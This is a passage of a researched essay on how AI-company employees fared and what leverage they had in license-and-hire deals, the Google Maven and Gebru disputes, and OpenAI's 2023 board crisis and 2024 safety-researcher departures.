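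The $500,000 is even less informative because the money belonged to the company. Employees would have received it only if Windsurf had shut down and distributed its cash, a possibility Walker (2025) raised that weekend in *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*. He also relayed a report that employees with vested shares would be paid, presumably from the same half as the investors. But start-up shares usually start to vest only after a year, and Walker wrote that most of Windsurf's employees had not been there that long. TechCrunch later confirmed that people hired within the previous year got nothing from Google's payment. If Walker was right that they were the majority, the typical Windsurf employee got no money from the $2.4 billion deal.

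Treating them better would have been cheap. Another $500,000 for each of the 200 would have cost $100 million, about 4% of what Google paid. The founders could have made that a condition of moving, and so could the other recruits if they had acted together. Nobody is publicly known to have done so, although private negotiations over the cash left in the company may have had the same purpose.

Early reports that many employees would be left with nothing prompted indignation in Silicon Valley over the weekend, according to Dotan and Newcomer (2025). On Monday, July 14, the coding start-up Cognition bought what was left of Windsurf, including the product, the brand, the customers and all the remaining staff. Cognition announced that all of these employees would share in the proceeds, including the first-year employees whom Google's deal had left out. It also said it would waive the one-year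 cliff and fully vest the shares employees had earned for their work so far.

Cognition had good commercial reasons to be generous. By its own account, Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 350 business customers, and it would have been hard to keep those customers if the people who ran the product had left in anger. But Cognition did not need those people for long. TechCrunch reported three weeks later that it had laid off about 30 of them and offered the rest buyouts. It could not take back the accelerated shares, however.

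### Scale AI and Character.AI

In June 2025, Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, instead of licensing its technology. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang told employees in a memo that the proceeds would go to shareholders and holders of vested equity, who would also share in the company's future growth. Ordinary staff with vested shares therefore got cash, even though Meta had no plans to hire most of them.

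Their jobs were less secure. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, who had replaced Wang, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. The deal probably contributed, since some of Scale's largest customers, including Google, were reportedly pulling back now that a competitor owned nearly half of the company. Any laid-off employees who had joined too recently to have vested shares would have had no payout to compensate them.

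The company that remains after such a deal can later fail. In August 2024, Google paid Character.AI, which lets users talk to AI characters, $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired its co-founder Noam Shazeer and several of his top people. The newsletter Latent Space lists the deal among those in which executives left and employees got "a rich payout" along with the remaining company. By October 2026 that company was bankrupt. It agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, less than 1% of what Google had paid. Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so employees who had kept shares probably lost them.

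Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, blames Google's deal in part because it "gutted the company". Lawsuits over harm to users followed, and Character.AI had to deal with them without the senior people who had gone to Google. Siegler concedes that the company's safety problems began before the deal, but argues that losing its founders cannot have helped solve them. Much else went wrong in the more than two years between the deal and the bankruptcy. Shortly before the bankruptcy, a second chief executive, Karandeep Anand, also left, this time for Disney, and took many of the technical staff with him.

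The Information (2026) reported that Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google had paid $2.7 billion largely to get him back. He could change employers again without losing his bargaining power, an advantage that the people who had stayed at Character.AI lacked because they could not take the company's value with them.

### Groq

Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq was much more generous to ordinary staff. Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's designs for chips that run AI models, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. About 90% of the employees were to join them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which described what each group would get:

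- People moving to Nvidia got cash for their vested shares. Their unvested shares became Nvidia stock at the same $20 billion valuation, and continued to vest on a schedule.
- About 50 of them got cash for everything, including shares that had not vested.
- People staying at Groq got cash for vested shares and a package that included a financial interest in the continuing company.
- Anyone who had worked at Groq for less than a year no longer had to wait for the cliff, whether they were moving or staying.

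This is close to what a purchase would have given them, and Groq had never before arranged for its employees to sell their shares. But the deal gave the most valuable people better terms. An engineer whose unvested shares became Nvidia stock had to keep working to collect it. The 50 got their money without that condition, although Nvidia may have given them separate reasons to stay.

The timing of the payments is uncertain. Axios reported that shareholders would get about 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of the year. In February, Kruppa (2026) reported in *Dealmaker* that Groq expected $17 billion in cash in three instalments by the end of 2026, and had just paid shareholders the first $7.6 billion, which is 45% of the cash, far less than 85%. Since 85% of $20 billion is exactly $17 billion, Axios' sources may have confused the total cash with the first instalment. *Why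 Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq*, by Ma, Kruppa and colleagues, noted when the deal was announced that the $20 billion might include later payouts. A slower schedule would delay the employees' money but wouldn't change who was entitled to it.

Nvidia's price made it easier to treat Groq's staff generously. Investors had valued Groq at nearly $7 billion a few months earlier, so they could almost triple their money while the staff did well too. Windsurf's investors and founders, by contrast, were dividing less than OpenAI had offered. The staff who stayed at Groq also kept a stake in the remaining company, which investors were valuing at $3.5 billion by August 2026, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*.

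### Poolside

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models for writing software, for $6 billion. The non-exclusive licence covers Model Factory, the system Poolside used to build its models. Poolside's founders stayed, but Nvidia offered jobs to 109 employees, including most of the technical staff. It also invested another $1 billion in the company, at a valuation of $12 billion before that investment.

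The 109 were nearly the whole technical team. Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, had told Latent Space a month earlier that fewer than 115 people, including himself, worked in engineering and research. Staying would have been unattractive for many of them, because Poolside could no longer train the largest models, while Nvidia could offer them both work and chips. Poolside had failed to meet a six-week deadline to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips.

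Reports differ on who gets the $6 billion. Autobound (2026), a sales-information service, summarized a French report as saying that the employees joining Nvidia would share it and the founders would get about $1 billion. That would give the 109 people an average of $55 million each. The best source is Poolside's letter to its investors, which the newsletter Newcomer obtained. TNW reported that Poolside told them it intended to distribute the $6 billion to them by the end of 2027. 杨, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, reports that Bloomberg's sources also said existing shareholders would receive a payout. The $1 billion figure for the founders probably comes from a misreading of Nvidia's investment, which went to the company.

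The $6 billion therefore belongs to the shareholders. Employees who own shares may get some of it, but as owners and not as Nvidia recruits. The terms of Nvidia's 109 job offers are not public. Latent Space wrote that everyone was "coming out with a lot of money", which may well be true, but it gave no figures for the staff.

| Start-up and buyer | What the buyer paid | Who moved | Terms for other staff | The start-up afterwards |
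|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Google (2024) | $2.7 billion | Shazeer and several top people | A "rich payout", by Latent Space's account | Bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Scale AI, Meta (June 2025) | $14.3 billion for 49% | Wang and some colleagues | Cash for vested equity | Laid off 14% of staff a month later |
| Windsurf, Google (July 2025) | $2.4 billion | Founders and about 40 staff in all | Nothing for first-year staff until Cognition's purchase | Sold to Cognition in three days |
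| Groq, Nvidia (December 2025) | About $20 billion | About 90% of staff | Cash for vested shares, no cliff, an interest in the company | Valued at $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
| Poolside, Nvidia (August 2026) | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | 109 staff offered jobs; founders stayed | A share of the fee if they own stock | Independent, with a new plan not yet public |

### Whether the deals are worth having

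Supporters of these deals compare them with what happens when a start-up fails. The newsletter startupstechvc argued that most start-ups in Windsurf's position lay off their teams and close, leaving the shares worthless. It credited Mohan with completing a complex transaction very quickly after OpenAI's bid collapsed, and with saving $2.3 billion for investors and employees with vested equity. A long merger review can endanger a coding start-up because customers and engineers may leave during it. Investors who get their money back can also fund new companies, which then compete for the same engineers.

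This defence is strongest for Poolside, which could no longer afford to compete at the frontier, and weaker for Windsurf. About half of the $2.3 billion went to people Google hired, so the ordinary holders of vested shares divided much less than that. Cognition's purchase also suggests that the business had other possible buyers, although nobody knows what Cognition would have offered for the whole company or whether it could have moved fast enough.

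Critics are more concerned about how the deals affect future start-ups. Engineers often accept a lower salary at a start-up in exchange for shares, on the understanding that they and the founders will be paid together if the company succeeds. Walker called such understandings the unwritten rules of start-ups and thought Windsurf's founders had damaged them. If an engineer believes that half of all successful exits will leave her with nothing, she should value her options at about half as much and ask for a higher salary. Start-ups with little cash would then find it harder to recruit, and the largest companies would become even more attractive. Walker also warned that even staff who were paid might be left on a "ghost ship", with the best engineers and the managers gone.

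Buyers are still pursuing these deals. In August 2026, Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license technology from Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents, and to hire some of its experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

### What decides whether ordinary staff are paid

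Whether employees are paid for vested shares depends mostly on the contract. Scale's employees received cash for their shares even though Meta wanted to hire few of them, because a company that distributes money to its shareholders has to include employees who own the same kind of share. Options give weaker protection, for the reasons Walker described.

The best predictor of what employees get for their unvested equity is how much the buyer needs the team. Nvidia wanted nine in ten of Groq's employees and replaced their unvested shares with its own stock. Google wanted about one in six of Windsurf's, and the deal gave the newest of the others nothing. Three days later, Cognition gave those same people accelerated vesting because it needed them to keep the product running.

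The effect of publicity is harder to assess. Online anger, a form of what Schmalz called societal power, may have made Cognition's terms more generous, but it did not visibly change how the parties divided Google's money. Groq's terms are better evidence that publicity mattered, because the company dropped the vesting cliff even for people who were not moving to Nvidia. Groq and Nvidia had seen the reaction to Windsurf five months earlier and may have wanted to avoid a repeat. But they were also dividing a much larger sum, and including the newest employees cost them relatively little.

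An engineer joining a start-up could ask for a contract that treats a license-and-hire deal as an acquisition, so that her shares vest if the founders leave and the company licenses its main technology. One recruit would rarely have the leverage to change a standard contract, but a founding researcher whom the start-up badly needed could ask for the clause to cover everyone. The clause would cost the company nothing until such a deal took place.

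## Google, 2018 to 2021: Project Maven and the dismissal of Timnit Gebru

Google's staff have asked for a say in what the company does with AI, which is harder to grant than the fairer share of the money that employees left behind by license-and-hire deals want. In 2018 thousands of them objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon drone programme, and Google let the contract lapse. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known researchers on the ethics of AI, lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper. More than 2,600 of her colleagues protested, but she did not get her job back.

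### The Maven contract

Project Maven was the US military's first major effort to work with technology companies on AI. According to The Intercept (2018), the military's 1,100 drones collected vast amounts of video, and the Pentagon wanted software to help analysts interpret it, partly to better target strikes against the Islamic State. Google won the work in September 2017 and hid its role behind a contractor, ECS Federal. Google's software flagged objects in the footage for people to review.

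Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) revealed that Google's sales team expected $15 million over the first 18 months and eventually $250 million a year. Executives also connected Maven with the Pentagon's JEDI cloud computing contract, worth $10 billion over ten years. Greene later admitted to staff that her figure had been wrong. She wrote that she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and led to more press coverage.

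### Refusals, signatures and resignations

Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and postponed the feature, according to one source in BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Another source said the group got the feature's scope reduced. Colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine, and current and former employees credited them with setting off the larger protest.

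Most staff outside the cloud division first heard of Maven in late February. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to a New York Times Magazine article excerpted by the AI Now Institute. Reporters broke the story in March. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Shane and Wakabayashi, in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, counted more than 3,100 signatures, including dozens from senior engineers. The total later passed 4,000, or about 5% of full-time staff. About a dozen people resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

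On June 1 Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 and there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, for purposes that violated international law and human rights, or in ways likely to cause overall harm.

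This was less than the staff had asked for. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) refused to cancel the existing contract, because "Google Cloud honors its contracts". The weapons pledge covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, so Google could have argued that video-labelling software fell outside it. The principles also allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Google said it had supplied only open-source software, which the Pentagon could keep using without Google's help.

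### What made Google give way

The number of signatures was not enough by itself, because signatures harm an employer only if they signal something worse to come. In mid-May, when nearly 4,000 people had signed and about a dozen were resigning, Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to sway the company.

The resignations mattered mainly as a sign that more employees might leave. If replacing an engineer cost Google $500,000, the dozen who left would have cost it $6 million, less than the contract was bringing in. But if Maven had grown to $250 million a year and Google had kept a fifth of that as profit, another 100 resignations, or one in forty of the people who signed, would have cost as much as a year's profit. Google's managers could not know whether that many would leave, but the first dozen resignations made it easier to believe.

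A tight hiring market made the threat more serious, and one of the people who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes the success of such campaigns to a coherent shared culture and high demand for a limited supply of AI talent. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, who said in 2019 that researchers "individually have a lot of power" because there weren't enough of them. But Belfield's main evidence of scarcity is the pay of AI specialists, and many of the signers were probably ordinary software engineers. Even the Group of Nine were replaceable. BNN Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily find others to do it. The market may explain why staff felt safe protesting better than it explains why Google gave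 in.

Senior researchers probably influenced the wording of the principles, since Greene wrote that Google had worked closely with "our leading AI researchers" on them. But none of these researchers is publicly known to have threatened to leave over Maven. The only one whose emails leaked, Google Cloud head scientist Fei-Fei Li, was worried about publicity and warned colleagues in September 2017 that the contract would be "red meat to the media".

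Of the explanations for Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract, bad press has the best direct evidence. Three people at the June meeting told Gizmodo that Greene had called the backlash terrible for the company and had said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). The timing also fits, because The Intercept had published the revenue forecasts the day before. But employees had created much of the story by leaking information about the contract, giving reporters a letter to quote and explaining their resignations to the press. A research summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) credits workers and the media jointly. That seems right, because reporters would have had much less to write about without the staff, and Google could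 have waited for the protest to fade if the press had not covered it.

Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed", but he thought they were better prepared by then (Fortune, 2021). Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google later shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, which made it harder for anyone to organise another protest.

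In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI. The protest is harder to credit for that decision, because Google lacked the security certification that Amazon and Microsoft already had. The Group of Nine may have contributed to the lack of certification by delaying the air gap.

### How Gebru lost her job

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had started it. She was well known for a 2018 study in which facial recognition systems misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. Google had featured her in promotional material as recently as May 2020, according to VentureBeat. That year she wrote a paper with four Google colleagues and several outsiders on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and biases. Such models help run search engines and digital assistants, and Google's main business relied on them.

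Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced Gebru's last email to her colleagues and the account that Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, sent to staff.

In a message to an internal group for women and their allies, Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. The policy staff gave her no feedback for two months. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by November 27. Google would not tell her who had objected. Her own manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document, and nobody answered her detailed reply. She urged the group to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, the company's leaders were not accountable for the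 results.

Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, and that the authors had shared this one a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. The reviewers then concluded that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru responded with conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone Dean and another executive, Megan Kacholia, had consulted. She said she would leave and work out an end date if Google refused. Dean said the company had accepted her resignation.

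Both accounts of the review could be largely true, since Google could have had early warning of the topic without having two weeks with a finished draft. The two sides also agree that Gebru threatened to leave. She told Bloomberg that she would have resigned after a transition period, according to Fortune (2020). Google instead ended her employment at once, telling her that her email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. "I hadn't resigned," she said in Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, adding that she had planned to discuss the conditions after her vacation.

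### The protest and what Google changed

According to the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants, 2,695 Google staff and 4,302 outsiders signed an open letter supporting Gebru. The staff who signed were about 2% of the parent company's workforce of about 135,000, compared with 5% for Maven. The signers wanted Google to explain its decision and commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Students also pledged to refuse recruitment by Google.

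On December 16 the Ethical AI team sent a longer list of demands (Fortune, 2020). They asked Google to offer Gebru a more senior job than her old one, to take Kacholia out of their reporting chain, and to have Kacholia and Dean apologise to her. They also wanted a public commitment to academic integrity and training for managers on race.

Google's main response came in February 2021. It put Marian Croak in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, and told staff on a Thursday that it would adjust its policies on diversity and research. The next day it fired Mitchell, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had co-authored the disputed paper and publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, so many saw her dismissal as part of the same dispute,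 though that does not settle whether Google's stated reason was true. Croak's appointment may have partly met the team's complaint about Kacholia, but Gebru did not return, and the team had now lost both of its leaders.

Samy Bengio, the senior scientist who had been Gebru's manager, also resigned. Apple had hired him by May, according to a Reuters item listed on NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell* page. Belfield uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice (trying to change an organisation) and exit (leaving it). As far as is publicly known, Bengio used only exit. He had excellent prospects elsewhere, and his departure probably hurt Google more than a typical signature did. But he left after Google had made its decisions, and nobody has reported that he offered to stay if it changed them.

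### Prominence and replacement cost

Gebru's fame made her threat to leave credible because other employers would want to hire her, but it did not necessarily make her more expensive to replace. The threat gave her little leverage if Google did not need her to stay. For example, if she could have earned $1 million elsewhere and Google expected to lose only $600,000 when she left, there would have been no surplus to divide, and Google would have let her go.

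No product depended on Gebru's next paper. A manager who thought her research would slow the company's language models might even have seen her departure as a benefit. So she was not a star for bargaining purposes, though she was far better known than many people who are. The Group of Nine had more bargaining power, even though the public never learned their names. Executives soon wanted something that the group was expected to build, and the group got at least a delay.

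Gebru's dismissal damaged Google's reputation among researchers and the public. Google may have underestimated that damage when it dismissed her. By February it had seen the petition, the press coverage and the students' pledge, but it evidently still preferred the damage to taking her back.

### Was Maven simply an easy win?

The Maven protest may have succeeded only because Google had little to lose. The contract brought in about $10 million a year and was due to expire, so Google could satisfy many of its critics by not renewing it. Even the projected $250 million a year was only about 0.2% of its parent company's 2017 revenue of $111 billion. The protesters' main request could also be stated in one sentence, and outsiders could check whether Google had granted it.

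This explanation is partly right, but it does not fully account for the Gebru dispute. Gebru asked Google to tell her who had reviewed her paper. Her request was as simple as ending a contract and would have cost almost no money to meet, but Google refused. Rehiring her later would also have cost far less than the revenue Google expected from Maven.

Gebru's demands would have taken more control from management than the Maven protesters' did. When Google let the Maven contract lapse, it gave up one customer's project but kept the power to choose the next. If it had granted Gebru's conditions, managers would have lost the ability to block a paper without defending the decision to its authors. Reinstating her would also have required executives to admit that they had wronged her, while the people behind Maven could say that a contract had ended on schedule. Both disputes drew intense bad press,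 but Google gave in only on Maven, so bad press works best when the company can stop it with a small concession.

The Maven protesters' second win was a pledge from Google on weapons. The contract's small size does not explain this concession, because the pledge applied to future contracts of any size and Google made it when military work was central to Greene's plans. But Google drafted the pledge itself and left plenty of room for military work. By November 2021 it was seeking part of another large Pentagon cloud contract, the successor to JEDI, and it later won a share.

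### The end of the weapons pledge

Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance were still on its website on January 30, 2025. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the company removed its entire list of applications it would not pursue on February 4. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies were competing to lead it, so companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google now promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. A spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

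The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. In that time, staff could at least cite it when they objected to a project, as Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed out. But Google had made the promise to nobody in particular, so no customer could sue over the change and no union had to agree to it. In the 2018 announcement, Pichai had also reserved "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Keeping the pledge cost Google fairly little revenue while it could sell the military ordinary cloud services, but the cost rose as armed forces began to want the most capable AI models.

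In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, staff learned that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote anonymously, in a message that Belfield quotes, that organising against each dubious project in turn was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". To restore the weapons pledge, staff would have had to win the same fight again. In 2026, Google gave the Pentagon "any lawful use" terms despite a new staff letter. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports interviews with current and former employees, who said that layoffs and the closure of internal forums had left staff with less leverage by then.

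## OpenAI, 2023 and 2024: the threat of a mass walkout and the exits of safety researchers

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just removed. The directors had a much clearer idea of how many people might leave than Google's managers had in 2018, when a dozen employees resigned over Project Maven. OpenAI's staff got most of what they wanted within two days. In 2024, several safety researchers left the company one at a time. They had little visible effect on its research priorities, but they helped end exit agreements that put departing employees' shares at risk.

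### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI had outside investors, but the board of a non-profit controlled it. The non-profit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people, benefits all of humanity. On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The independent directors owned no shares in the company, according to the announcement (OpenAI, 2023).

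Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over as interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he quit as OpenAI's president within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two other senior researchers, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, left the same night, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend Altman tried to negotiate his return while the board looked for alternatives. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over management of OpenAI. Sutskever later testified that the talks were very brief because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

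On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Efrati reported in *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return* that Sutskever told staff Altman would not be back, and that dozens announced internally that they were quitting. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

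In the staff letter, released on Monday, the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and move to Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, two new independent directors took over, and Altman and Brockman returned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quoted the demands. Early reports counted about 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

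The directors held out for another day, and one person close to the talks said they were ready to test whether people would really leave. Meanwhile, investors explored legal action, and worried customers contacted Anthropic and other rivals. Late Tuesday night, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the signers had suggested, became chair of a new board. Its other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. When Altman formally resumed his job on November 29, he told staff, in a message that OpenAI published, "we didn't lose a single employee".

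### Why the threat was credible

People who threaten to resign together usually have to find new jobs separately, but Microsoft offered to hire everyone at OpenAI and could afford to. OpenAI employees typically had a base salary of at least $300,000 and equity worth $2 million over four years, according to the news aggregator Best of AI, which summarized a Business Insider report. On those terms, all 770 would have cost Microsoft about $2.5 billion over four years, less than a fifth of the $13 billion it had pledged to invest in OpenAI.

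Microsoft's offer depended on OpenAI's star researchers. Brockman announced that Pachocki, Madry and Sidor would help lead the new Microsoft group, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. An ordinary engineer could therefore move to a lab that already had research leaders. Microsoft extended the stars' offer to everybody else at OpenAI, whereas Google later left most of Windsurf's staff behind.

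Staff also had a common financial interest. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more, at a valuation of $86 billion. If employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that Altman's removal had put the sale in doubt. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it was back on track after his return.

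Shares normally give employees a reason to stay, but they can give them a reason to leave if they expect their colleagues to go. Suppose an engineer's OpenAI shares are worth $1 million if everyone stays, and lose value in proportion to the number who leave. Microsoft offers her a package worth $800,000. If she expects one colleague in ten to go, she is better off staying, because her shares will still be worth $900,000, but if she expects more than one in five to go, she is better off leaving. By Monday night 97% of the staff had signed the letter threatening to leave. Even if she thought only half of them meant it, she would have expected nearly half the company to go, and would have been better off leaving too.

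The threat could therefore be credible even though few people wanted to work for Microsoft. Wccftech reported that current and former employees had told Business Insider the plan was a bluff and that staff were relieved when they did not have to go. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted that it would. If the engineer in the example valued that promise at $400,000, she would leave only if she expected more than 60% of her colleagues to leave. If she also thought half of the signers were bluffing, she would stay. The directors might have won by waiting, but they would have risked the whole company.

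The directors also could not replace the whole staff at once without another AI lab's help. A merger with Anthropic might have provided that help, but it fell through, which left the directors with no good outside option. Horn and Wolinsky's model of interchangeable workers fits this case well.

It is less obvious why the threat moved directors who owned no shares. According to the signers and Sutskever's later testimony, Toner had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft's offer meant that, without OpenAI, the same people would probably have built the same kind of models for Altman at a company where the board had no authority. By agreeing to his return, the directors at least kept D'Angelo on the board, and the new board hired an outside law firm to review what had happened.

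### Sutskever's change of side

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, and most of its screenshots came from Murati. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the removal either way.

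Over the weekend his colleagues pressed him to change his mind. On Monday he said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the letter, which called for his own resignation as a director. In 2026 he told the court that the company would otherwise have been destroyed, and called his reversal a "Hail Mary", according to the Observer. He also testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares. That is hard to verify, but he had already taken a much larger financial risk by voting to remove Altman.

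Sutskever was one of the most sought-after AI researchers in the world, but this gave him no power over his colleagues. He could remove Altman only because he had a vote on the board. His reversal is good evidence that the staff's threat to leave was credible, since he knew them far better than the outside directors did and gave up on Altman's removal, which he had wanted for a year. He lost his board seat as a result.

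### Why so many people signed

Loyalty to Altman and Brockman best explains the first resignations. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor resigned two days before Microsoft's offer, when they had no guarantee of getting their jobs back. They could easily have found work elsewhere, but their resignations are still better evidence of conviction than signatures on the letter threatening a walkout.

Peer pressure can explain many of the last signatures but fewer of the early ones. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. The first 500 or so signed before anyone could know that the letter would be nearly unanimous, while the last 200 could see that Altman might return and would find very few names missing.

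Almost everyone had a financial reason to sign, and longtime employees with large shareholdings reportedly drafted the letter. People who wanted to protect their shares could also sincerely believe the directors were incompetent. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving staff an example, and the signers complained that it had no evidence to offer. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen to run the company, said the handling of Altman's removal had "seriously damaged our trust" and promised to investigate it, according to PYMNTS. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

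If the directors had shown the staff some of the 52 pages, fewer people might have signed. But Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, signed too (Reuters, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns*, 2023). So knowing about the allegations was not enough to keep someone on the board's side once the company seemed likely to collapse.

Most of the rank and file probably signed the letter mainly because they distrusted the board and were concerned for their shares. These motives favored the same choice, so the letter is poor evidence of what the same people would do if acting on their principles put their shares at risk.

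### Whether the staff defeated safety

The staff forced out three of the four directors whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit. But the board never told them that Altman had done anything unsafe, so they were not opposing a safety measure. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner gave a broader reason for his firing in sworn testimony, a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Altman told the same court that he believed he was honest.

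One of the allegations did concern safety. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board, and that she did not believe him. Sutskever's memo apparently described the same episode, but he had relied on Murati's account and later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. This would have made it an awkward example to give 770 sceptical employees, though perhaps still better than giving them no example.

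The revolt showed that the directors could not use their strongest safety power, dismissing the chief executive, without the staff's consent. Public evidence of a serious danger might have persuaded more employees to support the board. But the share price would still have fallen and rival employers would still have been eager to hire, and either could have been enough to make people leave.

The staff decided who governed the company, a far bigger change in company policy than the end of Project Maven. But Altman, the investors and Microsoft all wanted the same outcome. Employees who objected to a dangerous product, or to a contract like the one OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in 2026, would probably have to oppose their chief executive and investors, and they could not count on Microsoft to offer all of them jobs.

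### The superalignment team

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find within four years ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time.

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. On May 17 Leike wrote on X that he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point", as CNN (2024) reported. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that its research was becoming harder. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team within days, according to *The Breaking Point* (2025).

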